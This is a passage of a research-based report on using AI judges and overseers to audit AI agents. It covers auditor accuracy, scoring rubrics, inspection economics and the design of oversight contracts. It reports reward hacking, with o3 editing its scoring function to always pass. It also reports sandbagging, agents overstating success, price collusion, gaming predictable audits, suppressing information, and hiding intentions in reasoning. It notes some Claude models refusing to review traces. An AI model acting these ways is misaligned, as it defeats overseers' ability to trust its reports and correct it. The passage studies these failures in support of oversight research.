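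A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work to make it always give a passing grade. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the traces under METR's original prompt, so a company that switches its overseer to a new model has to check that the model will do the job.

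Sandbagging is harder to catch than reward hacking because a deliberate mistake can look like an ordinary one, while a hack has to appear in the code. METR found that access to the agent's written reasoning was important for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for detecting reward hacking.

The 80% figure probably overstates these auditors' accuracy on subtler cases. METR says its prompted examples are often obvious, and that strong results on the dataset are neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. Long traces from real incidents pose other problems. METR's investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, quoted by Hall and Thompson, found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose trace it was reading.

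### Checking one requirement at a time

The closest agreement between an AI judge and people comes from *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where the judge answers very narrow questions. The benchmark has 842 tasks in fields such as software, business and design. Each task has a rubric of separate requirements, some about the finished files and others about how the agent worked, such as whether it checked a change after making it. A model drafted the rubrics, and two experts then split them into single items with clear conditions for passing.

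The judge, GPT-5.5, inspected the trace and the final files. On 50 tasks performed by Claude Opus 4.8, it agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions, about as often as it agreed with itself when it judged the same runs twice.

An agent's score can magnify the disagreements that remain. SkillForgeBench reports a loose score, the share of requirements met, and a strict score, the share of tasks on which the agent met every requirement. On a rubric of eight items, a judge that errs on 4% of items independently gets all eight right only 72% of the time. Li and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same 50 tasks. These are the scores for the finished work when agents had written instructions to follow:

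| Agent | Loose, GPT-5.5 judging | Loose, Sonnet 5.5 judging | Strict, GPT-5.5 judging | Strict, Sonnet 5.5 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82% | 78% | 52% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79% | 73% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 66% | 20% | 8% |

Both judges rank the agents in the same order. But they differ by 4 points on Opus 4.8's loose score and by 22 points on its strict score, and its strict lead over GLM-5.2 is five tasks under one judge and one under the other. People gave Opus 4.8 a strict score of 54%, which is much closer to GPT-5.5's score than to the other judge's. They checked only Opus 4.8's runs, though, so the 96% may not hold for the other two agents.

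### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the judge decides | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a whole run succeeded | Accuracy | 76–91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether a conversation passes the gate | Recall | 0 of 23 defects |
| Hall and Thompson | Whether a trace contains a given kind of misconduct | Recall at 5% false positives | Nearly all, and about 80% |
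| Li and colleagues | Whether one requirement is met | Agreement with people | 96% |

Part of the difference comes from the measures used. In the sample of 80 ordering conversations, at least one of the two labellers found a defect in 16. A gate that flagged nothing would have been right about the other 64. Its recall would be zero, but its accuracy would be 80%, which is within the range of the phone judges.

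Some faults also require a judge to compare more of the trace than others. A judge can spot an edited grading function in one place, but has to connect several parts of the trace to notice that "confirm my order" refers to a price from three messages earlier. A detailed rubric reduces this work by telling the judge what to look for, but someone has to write it, and it covers only the faults that person thought of. SkillForgeBench measures agreement on the items in its rubrics, so a fault that no item mentions doesn't lower the 96% agreement.

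None of the four figures measures how well a judge would spot a missing rounding rule. The billing company can measure this by again planting known faults, including some that span several agents, and counting how many change the final score. Counting the judge's notes instead would have missed the disconnected gate.

### Leaving the logic to a solver

A judge model can get every fact right and still combine the facts wrongly. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, try to prevent this by giving the logic to a program:

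1. A language model splits the user's request into small facts to check.
2. Ordinary code copies facts that appear in the trace as structured data, such as prices. A language model extracts the others.
3. The system writes the requirements as formulas in Dafny, a language for proving that programs meet a specification.
4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, determines whether the facts satisfy all of them.

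In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the arrival day. The agent books a flight for $450 that lands on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The solver finds that the $750 total is within the budget but the hotel starts a day before the flight arrives, so the run fails.

FormalJudge's reported gain over a plain judge model is 16.6% on average. The average gain was about 16 percentage points on a test of safe behaviour, 9 on a test of following users' constraints and 28 on a test of detecting fabricated results. A judge that could write and run its own Python checks achieved some of this gain, but FormalJudge still beat it by about 11 points on average. A short Python program can evaluate the same formulas as a solver once the facts of a finished run are fixed, so much of the benefit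 may come from having to list the facts one by one.

The figures also depend on how the runs were labeled. Zhou and colleagues used the majority vote of three frontier models as the correct answer, not labels from people. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge model in the main comparison. If all three models made the same error, it would be counted as correct.

Language models still choose the facts, extract many of them and translate the request into formulas. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the first two steps, but translation can also go wrong. In the Paris example, the user asked for a hotel booking that starts on the arrival day, but the formula also allows a later start. The solver would therefore approve a booking from 17 March, which would leave the user without a room for the first night. Likewise, if the model leaves the Swiss rounding rule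 out of its list of requirements, the solver will correctly prove that the wrong invoices meet every requirement on the list.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Most of these tests contain a far higher share of bad runs than a company would normally see. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a judge model to screen 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, it found that agents had severely overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions.

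Suppose an overseer reads 10,000 runs of the billing agents, and 1% of the runs are faulty. The overseer catches 80% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags (14%) are correct. If an overseer with the same error rates were used on the reviewed part of MALT, where 62% of the traces show some unwanted behaviour, about 96% of its flags would be correct. An overseer can therefore look trustworthy in testing but raise mostly false alarms in use, even though its error rates are the same.

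The flag rate is also a poor measure of how good an agent is. A flawless agent would have 5% of its runs flagged, and one with twice as many faults as in the table would have 6.5%.

If the company knows the overseer's error rates, it can work backwards from the flags. Epidemiologists use a formula for this that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to judge models:

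true fault rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

For the billing agents, this gives (5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 1%, which is correct.

The correction fails when the overseer flags nothing, as happened with the ordering agent's gate. The top of the fraction is then zero or negative, so the estimate can't be above zero, however many defects there really are. The correction also fails if the overseer flags faulty and sound runs equally often, because the bottom of the fraction is then zero.

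A more common difficulty is that the company doesn't know the false-positive rate exactly. If the real rate were 6% and the company assumed 5%, it would estimate that 2.3% of runs were faulty instead of 1%. If the real rate were 4%, the estimate would be below zero. To estimate the fault rate with a standard error of half a percentage point, people would have to label about 5,400 sound runs to measure the false-positive rate, in addition to the 10,000 runs the overseer reads. They could get the same precision without an overseer by reading about 400 runs chosen at random.

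Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not good enough where a company must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. For rare faults, the estimates are useful only if people check the flagged runs. People who read the 575 flagged runs find the 80 that are really faulty. Dividing 80 by the recall of 80% gives an estimate of 100 faulty runs, which no longer depends on the false-positive rate. The standard error is then only about a tenth of a percentage point, provided the company has measured the recall well, for instance with planted faults.

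The 1.8% figure is the share of coding sessions that a judge flagged. The researchers spot-checked severe cases while refining the rubric, but if the final judge wrongly flagged just 1% of sound sessions, more than half of its flags would be false.

### Adding a second reviewer

People can read fewer flags if a second overseer checks them first. The first overseer should then flag runs readily, because the second never sees the runs that the first lets through. Suppose the first catches 95% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Of the flagged runs, the second confirms 85% of the faulty ones and 2% of the sound ones.

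| | Faulty runs | Sound runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the first overseer | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| Confirmed by the second | 81 | 20 | 101 |

The two overseers together catch about as many faults as the single overseer did, but they raise 101 flags instead of 575, and about 80% of those 101 are correct. The second overseer reads only 11% of the runs, so it can be a slow and expensive model.

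This calculation assumes that the two overseers' errors are independent. At the other extreme, the first overseer has already wrongly flagged every sound run that the second would wrongly flag, and both overseers catch the same faults. The second would then confirm flags on 198 of the 9,900 sound runs (2%) and on 85 faulty runs. Only 30% of these 283 flags would be correct.

Judges from different model families share errors. Among the hardest runs in MobileJudgeBench, the Qwen judges misjudged 22 of the 48 that the GPT-5-mini judges misjudged. If the errors were unrelated, the overlap would have been about four runs. The overlap was greatest for failed runs that judges accepted as successes. The Qwen judges accepted 17 of the 18 that the GPT-5-mini judges accepted. Some runs are probably hard for any model to judge, and a second model helps little with those. A judge may also favour agents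 from its own model family.

Giving the second overseer a different job may reduce the overlap. In the study of coding sessions, Claude Opus 5 was the judge. While refining the rubric, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol review each case the judge called severe. GPT-5.6 Sol first wrote the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubric, but they don't report how many false alarms this removed. The company can measure the overlap by having people label a sample of the runs both overseers flagged.

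### How many runs a comparison takes

Even a perfect judge needs many runs to tell two similar agents apart, because luck affects each agent's results. Suppose one coder succeeds 80% of the time and another 85%. The company wants at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of runs each coder needs is then approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

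Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, and 7.85 comes from the two chances the company chose. For success rates of 0.80 and 0.85, *n* is about 900.

Now suppose the judge fails 10% of good runs and passes 10% of bad ones. The first coder's score becomes 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and the second's becomes 78%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, and both scores are closer to 50%, where chance has more effect. The formula now gives about 1,800 runs for each coder, so the judge's errors double the number of runs the company has to pay for.

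Comparing two coders takes fewer tasks if both work on the same ones, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. If exactly one of the two succeeds on 15% of the tasks, about 470 tasks are enough to tell them apart with a perfect judge. Without shared tasks, distinguishing the two best agents in SkillForgeBench, which have strict scores of 40.9% and 36.8%, would take about 2,200 tasks per agent, and the benchmark has 842.

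More runs don't help if the judge's error rates differ between the two coders. Suppose the weaker coder writes confident summaries, so the judge passes 35% of its bad runs but only 10% of the other coder's. The weaker coder's score is then 79%, and the stronger one's is still 78%. With enough runs, the company would become almost certain that the weaker coder is better. To detect this, people have to label some runs from each coder and compare the judge's error rates for the two.

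## How do agents respond to inspection and to being rewarded on the overseer's score?

So far, the agents in the billing example have mostly worked the same way whether or not anyone scored them. But companies usually score agents to improve their work, and the scores can change what the agents do, sometimes for the worse. Researchers disagree about whether the economics of incentives applies to software.

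### The dispute over incentives

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that incentive pay does not influence an AI agent. That leaves only monitoring and bonding from the usual remedies for moral hazard. For software, bonding mostly means built-in limits, such as a cap on what the agent can spend.

Other papers model agents that do respond to pay. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume that an agent maximises the user's payment minus the cost of the task. It acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with its provider, a company that wants to charge more than it spends and may pass that aim on through design or training. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that a supervisor agent delegating to specialised agents resembles an employer who can't see how hard the staff work. The resemblance shows that the specialised agents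 can act unobserved, but not that a bonus would help, since a language model may have no aversion to effort for the bonus to overcome.

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, works out a detailed model of agents that respond to rewards and penalties. A designer employs *n* identical agents. Each spends an amount *e* of some resource, such as computing time, at a cost of ½*ce*². The designer sees only a noisy measure of the total, and the variance of the noise is *G*(*n*)σ². *G* rises ever faster with team size because larger teams are harder to measure. Each agent receives a fixed sum plus *b* for every unit of measured output, and dislikes variation in its pay to a degree *r*. If a unit of output sells for *q*, the best incentive for a team of a given size is:

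b = q ÷ (1 + r · c · G(n) · σ²)

Noisier measurement therefore calls for weaker incentives, but the designer can also change the size of the team. Ray proves that the best team gets smaller as noise, risk aversion or the cost of resources rises, and that incentives weaken less than they would if the team's size were fixed.

For example, if *G*(*n*) is *n*² and *r* · *c* · σ² is 0.01, the best team has 10 agents and *b* is half of *q*. If the variance of the noise then quadruples, the best team has 5 agents and *b* is still half of *q*. A designer who had to keep all 10 agents would instead cut *b* to a fifth of *q*.

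Ray's abstract presents constant incentives as a general result, but the paper's third proposition shows that they stay exactly constant only if *G* is a power of team size, as *n*² is. The model also depends on machines disliking risk, because otherwise the best team size would have no limit. Ray's extended model adds a supervisor that pays to reduce the noise only because this makes its own pay vary less, so a supervisor indifferent to risk would not monitor at all. Ray defends the assumption that machines dislike risk by arguing that very low payoffs could exhaust an agent's budget and make it power down. That might describe an agent that trades on its own account, but the billing company pays for its coder's computing whatever the score. Ray assumes that agents respond to incentives and does not test this.

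### Four ways a score can have an effect

Part of the dispute disappears once it is clear what the score changes.

| Route | What the score changes | Who or what has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | The training procedure |
| Selection | Which agent gets the next job | The company |
| Permissions | What the agent may do next time | The software that controls access |
| Payment | The vendor's income | People at the vendor |

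None of these routes requires the agent to want anything. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized" in this sense and distinguishes it from conscious reasoning about rewards. Darapaneni and colleagues may well be right about a deployed agent, but their argument doesn't apply to a model still in training.

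Selecting agents by score changes which agents a company uses, even if no agent changes its behaviour. It also favours lucky agents. If a company tries 20 coding agents on 100 runs each, and all of them have a true success rate of 80%, the best score will be around 87% by chance alone. The winner's score will then fall back to around 80% on later runs.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes a five-level ladder of permissions. An agent starts with read-only access, then earns the right to draft documents, send messages, and run code. At the top level it can spend money, delete data, or sign agreements, but a person must approve each action. An agent is promoted for verified good work and automatically demoted after a verified incident. The ladder limits the damage an untested agent can do, whether or not the agent values authority. Its weakness is that success at one level is little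 evidence that an agent can handle the next. For example, a coding agent that writes good drafts has not shown that it can safely delete customer records.

Su cites work by Saig and colleagues on the problem that a vendor paid by the token (the unit of text that models process) can gain by choosing a model that suits its own costs. *Teaming Up with AI* favours outcome-based pricing, which would tie the vendor's fee to the agent's performance.

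### What happens when a prompt mentions a reward

A company could also simply tell the agent that a reward depends on its work. Su tested this with 60 tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. In half the runs, Su added a message to the neutral prompt telling the agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. A small model's success rate was 90% with the neutral prompt alone and 87% with the added message, a difference well within chance.

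The test could easily have missed a modest effect, because the models always succeeded at three of the four kinds of task, which left 15 informative tasks. Su also found that allocating resources differently raised success to 100%, but this doesn't show that agents respond to rewards. The new allocation used a larger model for the more valuable tasks, let it think for longer and retried every failed attempt once.

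Models respond to incentives when a prompt states the payoff of each choice. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose among truthful and distorted reports. They nearly always picked the report with the highest expected payoff when a table listed the payoffs. When they had only a description of the audit policy and had to work out the best choice themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest expected payoff.

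These findings are compatible because a model can read which option to choose from a table of payoffs, much as it can from an instruction, whereas Su's message gave the model no new option and no information about how to solve the task. Penalties between agents also do not reliably work as they do between people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding a punishment stage, which sustains cooperation among people, did not increase cooperation among language models of any size tested.

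### How often to inspect

Suppose that a shortcut gains the agent *g* compared with honest work if nobody notices, and costs it *L* if the overseer catches it. The overseer inspects a share *p* of runs and detects a shortcut in an inspected run with probability *d*. It therefore catches a shortcut with probability *pd*. The expected gain from taking one is:

(1 − pd) · g − pd · L

This is zero or less when:

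p ≥ g ÷ (d · (g + L))

If *g* is 1, *L* is 4 and *d* is 80%, the overseer has to inspect at least 25% of runs. At exactly 25%, the agent does equally well on average whether it takes the shortcut or works honestly, so the company should inspect slightly more.

The formula also shows that, with the same gain and loss, inspection can't work if the overseer detects fewer than 20% of shortcuts, even if it inspects every run. The company would need a better overseer or a larger penalty.

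False alarms raise the required inspection rate because they penalize honest work too. If the overseer wrongly flags a share *f* of inspected honest runs, and the agent loses *L* each time, the denominator becomes *d*(*g* + *L*) − *fL*. The required rate then rises from 25% to about 26% if *f* is 5%, and to about 31% if *f* is 20%.

For a vendor, *g* could be the money saved by running a cheaper model, and *L* the penalty in the contract. In training, both are amounts of reward. Training favours whichever behaviour gets more reward on average, whether or not the model has learned the formula. For a finished agent with no stake in the score, *g* and *L* may have no meaning. In that case, inspection helps the company find faults but doesn't deter the agent.

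A company that inspected only 1% of runs to save money would need a huge penalty (*L* = 124 in the example). Contracts usually cap penalties well below that, and a model in training would be penalized so rarely that it might learn little from it.

### Why the agent must not be able to predict an inspection

The formula has to hold for each run as the agent sees it. If the overseer inspects every fourth run and the agent has learned the pattern, the average inspection rate is still 25%, but the agent can take shortcuts in the other three runs without risk. Su considers predictable audits equivalent to no audit for an agent that games them. They can be worse, because the overseer reads only the honest runs and reports a perfect record.

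Inspection can fail to deter shortcuts even if an agent has only an imperfect clue about when it is being inspected. Suppose test data appears in 90% of inspected runs and 10% of the others. When an agent sees no test data, the chance that it is being inspected falls from 25% to under 4%, so it benefits from taking the shortcut in 70% of runs. To deter shortcuts in those runs as well, the company would have to inspect 75% of runs instead of 25%.

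The simplest remedy is to record every run and, once the runs have finished, choose which ones to inspect, so that nothing during a run can reveal the choice. This doesn't help with an inline reviewer, which has to act during the run, or with an evaluation that looks artificial from the start.

Agents can also influence which runs an overseer reads. If the overseer mainly reads runs in which the coder admits to difficulties, the coder will be inspected less if it leaves them out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* calculated the best reports for 600 synthetic cases. When the report's content affected the audit, suppressing information was best in 26–40% of cases, depending on the scoring rule. When audits were independent of the report, telling the truth was always best. Making 10% of the auditing independent made telling the truth best in 98% of cases. A company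 can therefore concentrate on suspicious runs, provided it also inspects a random sample of the rest.

### Telling agents that someone is watching

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested whether telling agents they are being monitored changes their behaviour. Two copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Researchers measured collusion by profit, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Some prompts told the agent that the government was monitoring its behaviour, its thoughts or both to ensure that it wasn't colluding.

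| Instruction | No notice | Behaviour | Thoughts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint to cooperate | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Maximise profit, with an order to collude | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

With the plain instruction, announcing that the government monitored behaviour reduced collusion somewhat, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. With the hint to cooperate, announcing that the government monitored thoughts nearly doubled collusion. That increase is hard to dismiss as chance, although it is one of nine comparisons and the study doesn't establish its cause. A judge model that read the agents' reasoning gave almost the same estimate of collusion with or without that announcement, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the increase.

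The notices mentioned no penalty, so they changed the agent's belief about *p* in the formula without giving it an *L*. In the study, the same model also acted as a "warden" that imposed fines. Collusion fell only from 0.44 to 0.39 in the two-firm market, and it rose from 0.15 to 0.31 in a three-firm market. But the warden had instructions to keep fines as low as possible, and in the two-firm market the fines took about 4% of profits, roughly a quarter of what the firms gained by colluding. Fines that small would still leave a perfectly rational agent better off colluding, so the result doesn't show that agents ignore serious penalties.

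The small model's results also don't predict well how stronger models behave. When the instruction included a request to avoid collusion, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.20 to 0, while the small model set higher prices and earned less. A clear rule may affect a capable agent more than a warning that it is being watched, but the study didn't test the monitoring notices on GPT-5.4.

### When the overseer responds too

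The inspection formula treats *p* as something the company controls. If the overseer decides for itself when to look, and gains only by catching shortcuts, it will look less often once shortcuts become rare. Agarwal and colleagues analyse this as a game between an agent and an auditor. When detection is certain, the inspection rate at which neither side gains by changing its behaviour is *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*), the formula above with *d* equal to 1. At that point, the share of honest runs is:

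(reward for a catch − cost of an inspection) ÷ (reward for a catch + penalty for inspecting an honest run)

The agent's penalty *L* doesn't appear in this second formula. Suppose the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 1 per inspection, and faces no further penalty for inspecting honest runs. The agent is then honest in 90% of runs. Raising *L* from 4 to 9 halves the inspection rate, from 20% to 10%, but the agent is still honest in 90% of runs. The heavier penalty makes inspection less worthwhile, so the auditor inspects less often, which cancels out the penalty's added deterrence.

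A company can avoid this by having a program choose a fixed share of runs at random. The problem is harder to avoid when a developer trains the agent and the auditor together, because both keep adapting. Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards during training. They trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in both roles. The agent wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then wrote a test meant to expose a bug, or declined. After each round, a controller chose one of eight reward tables based on which had worked best.

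With changing rewards, wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all responses. With fixed rewards, or with the agent trained alone, the figure ended at about 60–62%. The study ran each version only once, so the effect of luck is unknown. On 400 new problems, the agent trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions. But it solved fewer problems, because it declined far more often. In a separate test without an auditor, an agent that earned a positive reward for declining ended up declining nearly everything.

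### Rewarding what the overseer can measure

Declining a task is an easy way to avoid being wrong. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain the general problem, which arises when an agent divides its effort among several tasks and the principal can measure some much better than others. A stronger reward for the measured tasks makes the agent less willing to work on the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the principal should weaken the reward, and in some cases pay a fixed wage. Their best-known example is teachers, who may neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores in basic skills.

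Suppose the coder in the billing project has 25 units of computing time to divide between accurate invoices, which the overseer scores, and clear documentation, which the overseer doesn't score. If it spends *m* units on accuracy and *u* on documentation, its work is worth 4√*m* + 3√*u* to the company.

| How the coder divides its time | Accuracy | Documentation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best division | 16 | 9 | 25.0 |
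| Equal division, with no reward | 12.5 | 12.5 | 24.7 |
| Reward for accuracy alone | 25 | 0 | 20.0 |

The reward raises the score but lowers the value of the work. The company might still gain if the reward also made the coder use more computing time, but total computing time would have to rise by more than half.

The argument holds even if the agent doesn't dislike effort, as long as its tasks compete for something limited, such as computing time or the length of an answer. If the coder can document its work fully without taking time from the invoices, rewarding accuracy does no harm. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different agents. The company could reward a coder for accurate invoices and have another agent write the documentation, with no reward tied to its score.

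What an agent neglects depends on whether the overseer scores outcomes or steps. If the overseer scores only the final invoices, training may favour a coder that writes special code for the customers in the test set. If it scores each step, training may favour a tester that runs many trivial comparisons because each one looks diligent. Scoring both helps, but an agent can still neglect whatever neither score covers.

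Scores can also take account of what the agent and the auditor did together. Agarwal and colleagues measured the value of their system this way:

| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no flag | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, flagged | 0.5 |
| Agent declined | 0.1 |
| Correct program, wrongly flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not flagged | −1.0 |

A score based only on the final answer would treat both kinds of wrong program the same. The values still reflect a judgement about what matters. The agent that did well on familiar problems scored worse than the untrained model on the 400 new ones because it declined too many of them.

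### Scores that rise while the work gets worse

Even a score that covers everything the company wants contains errors, and training can exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The researchers used one large reward model as a stand-in for people's real preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

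When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the real quality followed this curve:

quality gained = k · (α − β · k)

Here *k* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, quality peaks when *k* is 2, and the gain is gone when *k* reaches 4. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

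Selecting prompts by the overseer's score is a form of optimisation, even though it involves no training. A company that tries hundreds of prompts for its coding agent and keeps the one the overseer scores highest may end up with the prompt that best exploits the overseer's mistakes.

In the phone-agent experiment by Wang and colleagues, the most accurate judge also produced the best agent, which suggests that the scorer's quality still matters in newer systems. Agents can also try to fool a scorer rather than just exploit its chance errors, as some did in July 2026. Su cites evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one environment can spread into broader misbehaviour.

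To detect over-optimisation, a company needs a measure that it does not use for rewards or selection. Su recommends setting aside some tasks, having someone verify their outcomes, and never letting the results affect the agent's reward. If the overseer's score keeps rising while results on those tasks fall, the company should stop optimising. These tasks gradually become less useful for detecting over-optimisation if developers keep choosing the version of the agent that does best on them.

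### Keeping written reasoning away from graders

An agent's written reasoning helps an overseer catch deliberate underperformance. But penalising the agent whenever that reasoning mentions a shortcut can teach it to hide its intentions instead of giving up the shortcut.

In September 2026, OpenAI described a practice of hiding an agent's reasoning from automated graders during training. A grader can still reward or penalise the agent's actions and results, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning and reports to people. The agent therefore gains nothing in training by making its reasoning look harmless. But some faults that are visible only in the reasoning go unpenalised.

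Developers also need to keep the two apart outside training. Suppose the billing company's developers compare ten versions of the coder and discard every version whose reasoning the monitor flags. No grader has seen the reasoning, but the remaining versions may include some that take the same shortcuts without writing about them. The developers can reduce this risk by using the monitor's alerts to find and fix the cause of a shortcut, and then choosing among versions based on what the agents did.

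## What keeps the overseer accurate and independent?

The billing company relies on its overseer's scores, but it can't watch the overseer read the traces. An overseer might hide a fault because someone rewards it for doing so, or pass every run without reading it. It might also read everything honestly and still favour the agent. Economists have developed remedies for bribery and neglect, mostly for people and firms. Bias in an honest overseer matters more when the overseer and the agent are both AI models.

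### The price of silence

An overseer paid a flat fee neither gains nor loses from a false report, so even a small bribe could change what it reports. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in a 1986 article, using a three-level model with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor, which corresponds to the overseer, sometimes finds evidence against the agent. It can hide that evidence but can't forge it, and the agent can secretly offer to pay the supervisor to hide it.

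Suppose the overseer finds proof that the coder skipped the tax checks, and a report would cost the coder's vendor 10 in penalties. The vendor would pay up to 10 for silence. Secret payments usually lose value on the way, for example because a favour is worth less to the person who receives it than it costs to provide. If 20% is lost, the overseer gets at most 8. To prevent the deal, the company needs:

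reward for evidence ≥ (1 − share lost) × cost of the report to the agent

The company therefore has to pay at least 8 for each report that contains evidence. If such cases arise in 20% of tasks, this adds an average of 1.6 per task to the overseer's ordinary fee.

The company can lower the reward it has to pay by making secret payments harder. If only half of a bribe's value reached the overseer, a reward of 5 would be enough. Halving the penalty would have the same effect, but it would also give the vendor less reason to do careful work. Under the inspection formula, heavier penalties let a company inspect fewer runs, but they also raise the reward needed to keep the overseer honest.

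An overseer that earns 8 for every fault it reports has a reason to invent faults, so it matters that it can't forge the evidence. The company could require the overseer to cite a step in a trace that the company stores itself, and pay only after someone has checked the citation. This works for a skipped tax check, but not for a verdict such as "the plan was badly thought out".

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an earlier version of the theory, shows what can happen without reliable evidence. In one example, an engineer samples the parts a worker has made and can understate the number of faulty ones. The principal sees only that the parts were delivered. A flat wage is enough to get a truthful report unless the engineer and the worker can make secret payments. In that case, no contract gets useful information out of the engineer, and the principal does better without an engineer.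 The engineer can become useful again if the principal later observes something related to quality, such as customer complaints, and ties the engineer's pay to it.

A later paper by Baliga, *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, reaches the less pessimistic conclusion that a supervisor can be worth hiring even if nobody can verify its reports and all three parties can collude.

The agent can also pay the overseer not to look at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to this case. In the billing example, the vendor expects to lose 2 per task (20% of 10), so it would spend up to 2 to stop the monitoring, and 1.6 of that would reach the overseer. An overseer that accepts gives up an expected reward of 1.6 but saves the cost of reading. If reading costs 0.4 per task, the reward for evidence has to rise from 8 to 10. If reading costs almost nothing, a reward of 8 is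 enough. This fits Bac and Kucuksenel's finding that the principal can ignore such deals when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information.

Tirole notes that hidden rewards usually take forms other than money. The working paper cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and that managers struggled to get information from them. Long relationships make such arrangements easier to sustain. Tirole suggests that this is one reason organisations use outside consultants, rotate inspectors and rely on impersonal rules. The billing company could likewise change its overseer every year, although each new one would have to learn the system.

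### Secret tests of the overseer

When an overseer reports nothing, a reward for evidence doesn't help the company find out whether the overseer has read anything. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract for this problem. In its example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check the till against the night's bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting, but if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

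Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Suppose the billing company plants a fault in 5% of runs and the other runs are sound. Suppose also that careful reading costs the overseer 1 per run and always finds a planted fault. Under the formula in Rahman's worked example, the company pays the overseer 20 (1 ÷ 0.05) for finding a planted fault and 1.05 (1 ÷ 0.95) for passing a sound run.

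| What the overseer does | Expected pay | Cost of reading | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports truthfully | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Passes everything unread | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Flags everything unread | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

At these payments, the overseer does equally well whether or not it reads, so slightly higher payments would make reading its best choice. Planting fewer faults is less work, but the company must then pay more for each one the overseer finds. If it planted faults in only 1% of runs, it would have to pay 100 for each one found.

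If a company copied this contract exactly, an overseer would lose its pay for reporting a real fault in a run without a planted one. In the example, diligent work leaves no real faults to find, but the billing company can't assume that. It should have someone check flags on runs without planted faults and pay the overseer for the correct ones.

Many organisations already use secret tests. Rahman describes how the US Transportation Security Administration shows baggage inspectors images of bombs that aren't there. When Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, asks workers to judge images, it mixes in some whose quality is already known.

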